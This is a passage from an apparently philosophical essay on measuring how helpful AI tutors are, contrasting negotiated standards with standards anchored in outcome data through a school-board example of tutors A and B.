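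Negotiating standards is easier than agreeing on every weight. People don't need a shared standard when an AI system has little effect on anyone else, so one student could use tutor A and another could use tutor B. A shared standard matters more when one person's assistant makes other people worse off. If the parties can't agree on one, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. That is riskier, because a developer could claim that everyone would accept the norms it prefers.

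Whether a negotiated standard is anchored depends on its content. A school might require a tutor to raise unaided exam marks by at least 0.10 standard deviations without lowering satisfaction. Tutor B would pass and tutor A would fail. This standard is anchored because exam results could show that everyone's expectations were wrong. The school wouldn't have to weight marks against satisfaction, but it would still have to choose the 0.10 threshold. A rule that a tutor must give hints before answers would not be anchored, because a transcript is enough to check compliance.

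Negotiation can make a standard workable and give the people affected a say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want a standard that nobody could reasonably reject, and no outcome data could show that a standard meets that condition.

### Agreeing on an outcome and agreeing on a verdict

Suppose a school board consults students and parents, gives satisfaction and marks equal weight, and waits for the trial results. Every member expects tutor A to win, but A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.10, so they were all wrong by the standard they had chosen. If they had instead read transcripts from both tutors and counted their own votes as the score, A would have won, and the trial couldn't have shown that the score was wrong.

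The difference depends on whether a mixed claim is impartial. For Alexandrova, it is impartial if, once researchers have made the value decisions about measures, methods and the level of evidence required, such values play no further part in whether they accept it. In a similar example from Railton, a roof collapses under snow and someone says that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes. The "ought" depends on people wanting roofs to stay up, but given that aim, the weight of the snow determines whether the two-by-sixes were strong enough.

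New facts can also reverse a ranking while the weights stay the same. Suppose the board learns that some of B's students had seen the exam questions in advance, and a second trial puts B's true gain in marks at 0.04. B's score falls to 0.02, so A now ranks above B.

An agreed choice of outcome therefore leaves the score open to correction, but only if people make a precise choice before they see the results. A company that preferred tutor A could wait for the trial results, set the weight on satisfaction at 0.75 and announce that A was more helpful. It would then be presenting its own preference as a measurement. The outcome must also be more than approval of the answer, or the score would again depend on the raters' verdicts.

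Facts can also bear on the choice of outcomes, as they did when the French statisticians looked at watchmaking. If the board chose exam marks as a sign of learning, but a year later B's students remember no more mathematics than anyone else, the board has a good reason to use a later test instead. Evidence can correct more of the board's choices the more those choices depend on further aims, such as learning.

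Evidence may still not settle which outcomes should count. Two students might both know exactly what each tutor would do for them, yet one might prefer the tutor who would bring better marks and the other the tutor who would bring greater satisfaction. If their school can afford only one tutor, it will have to choose by agreement.
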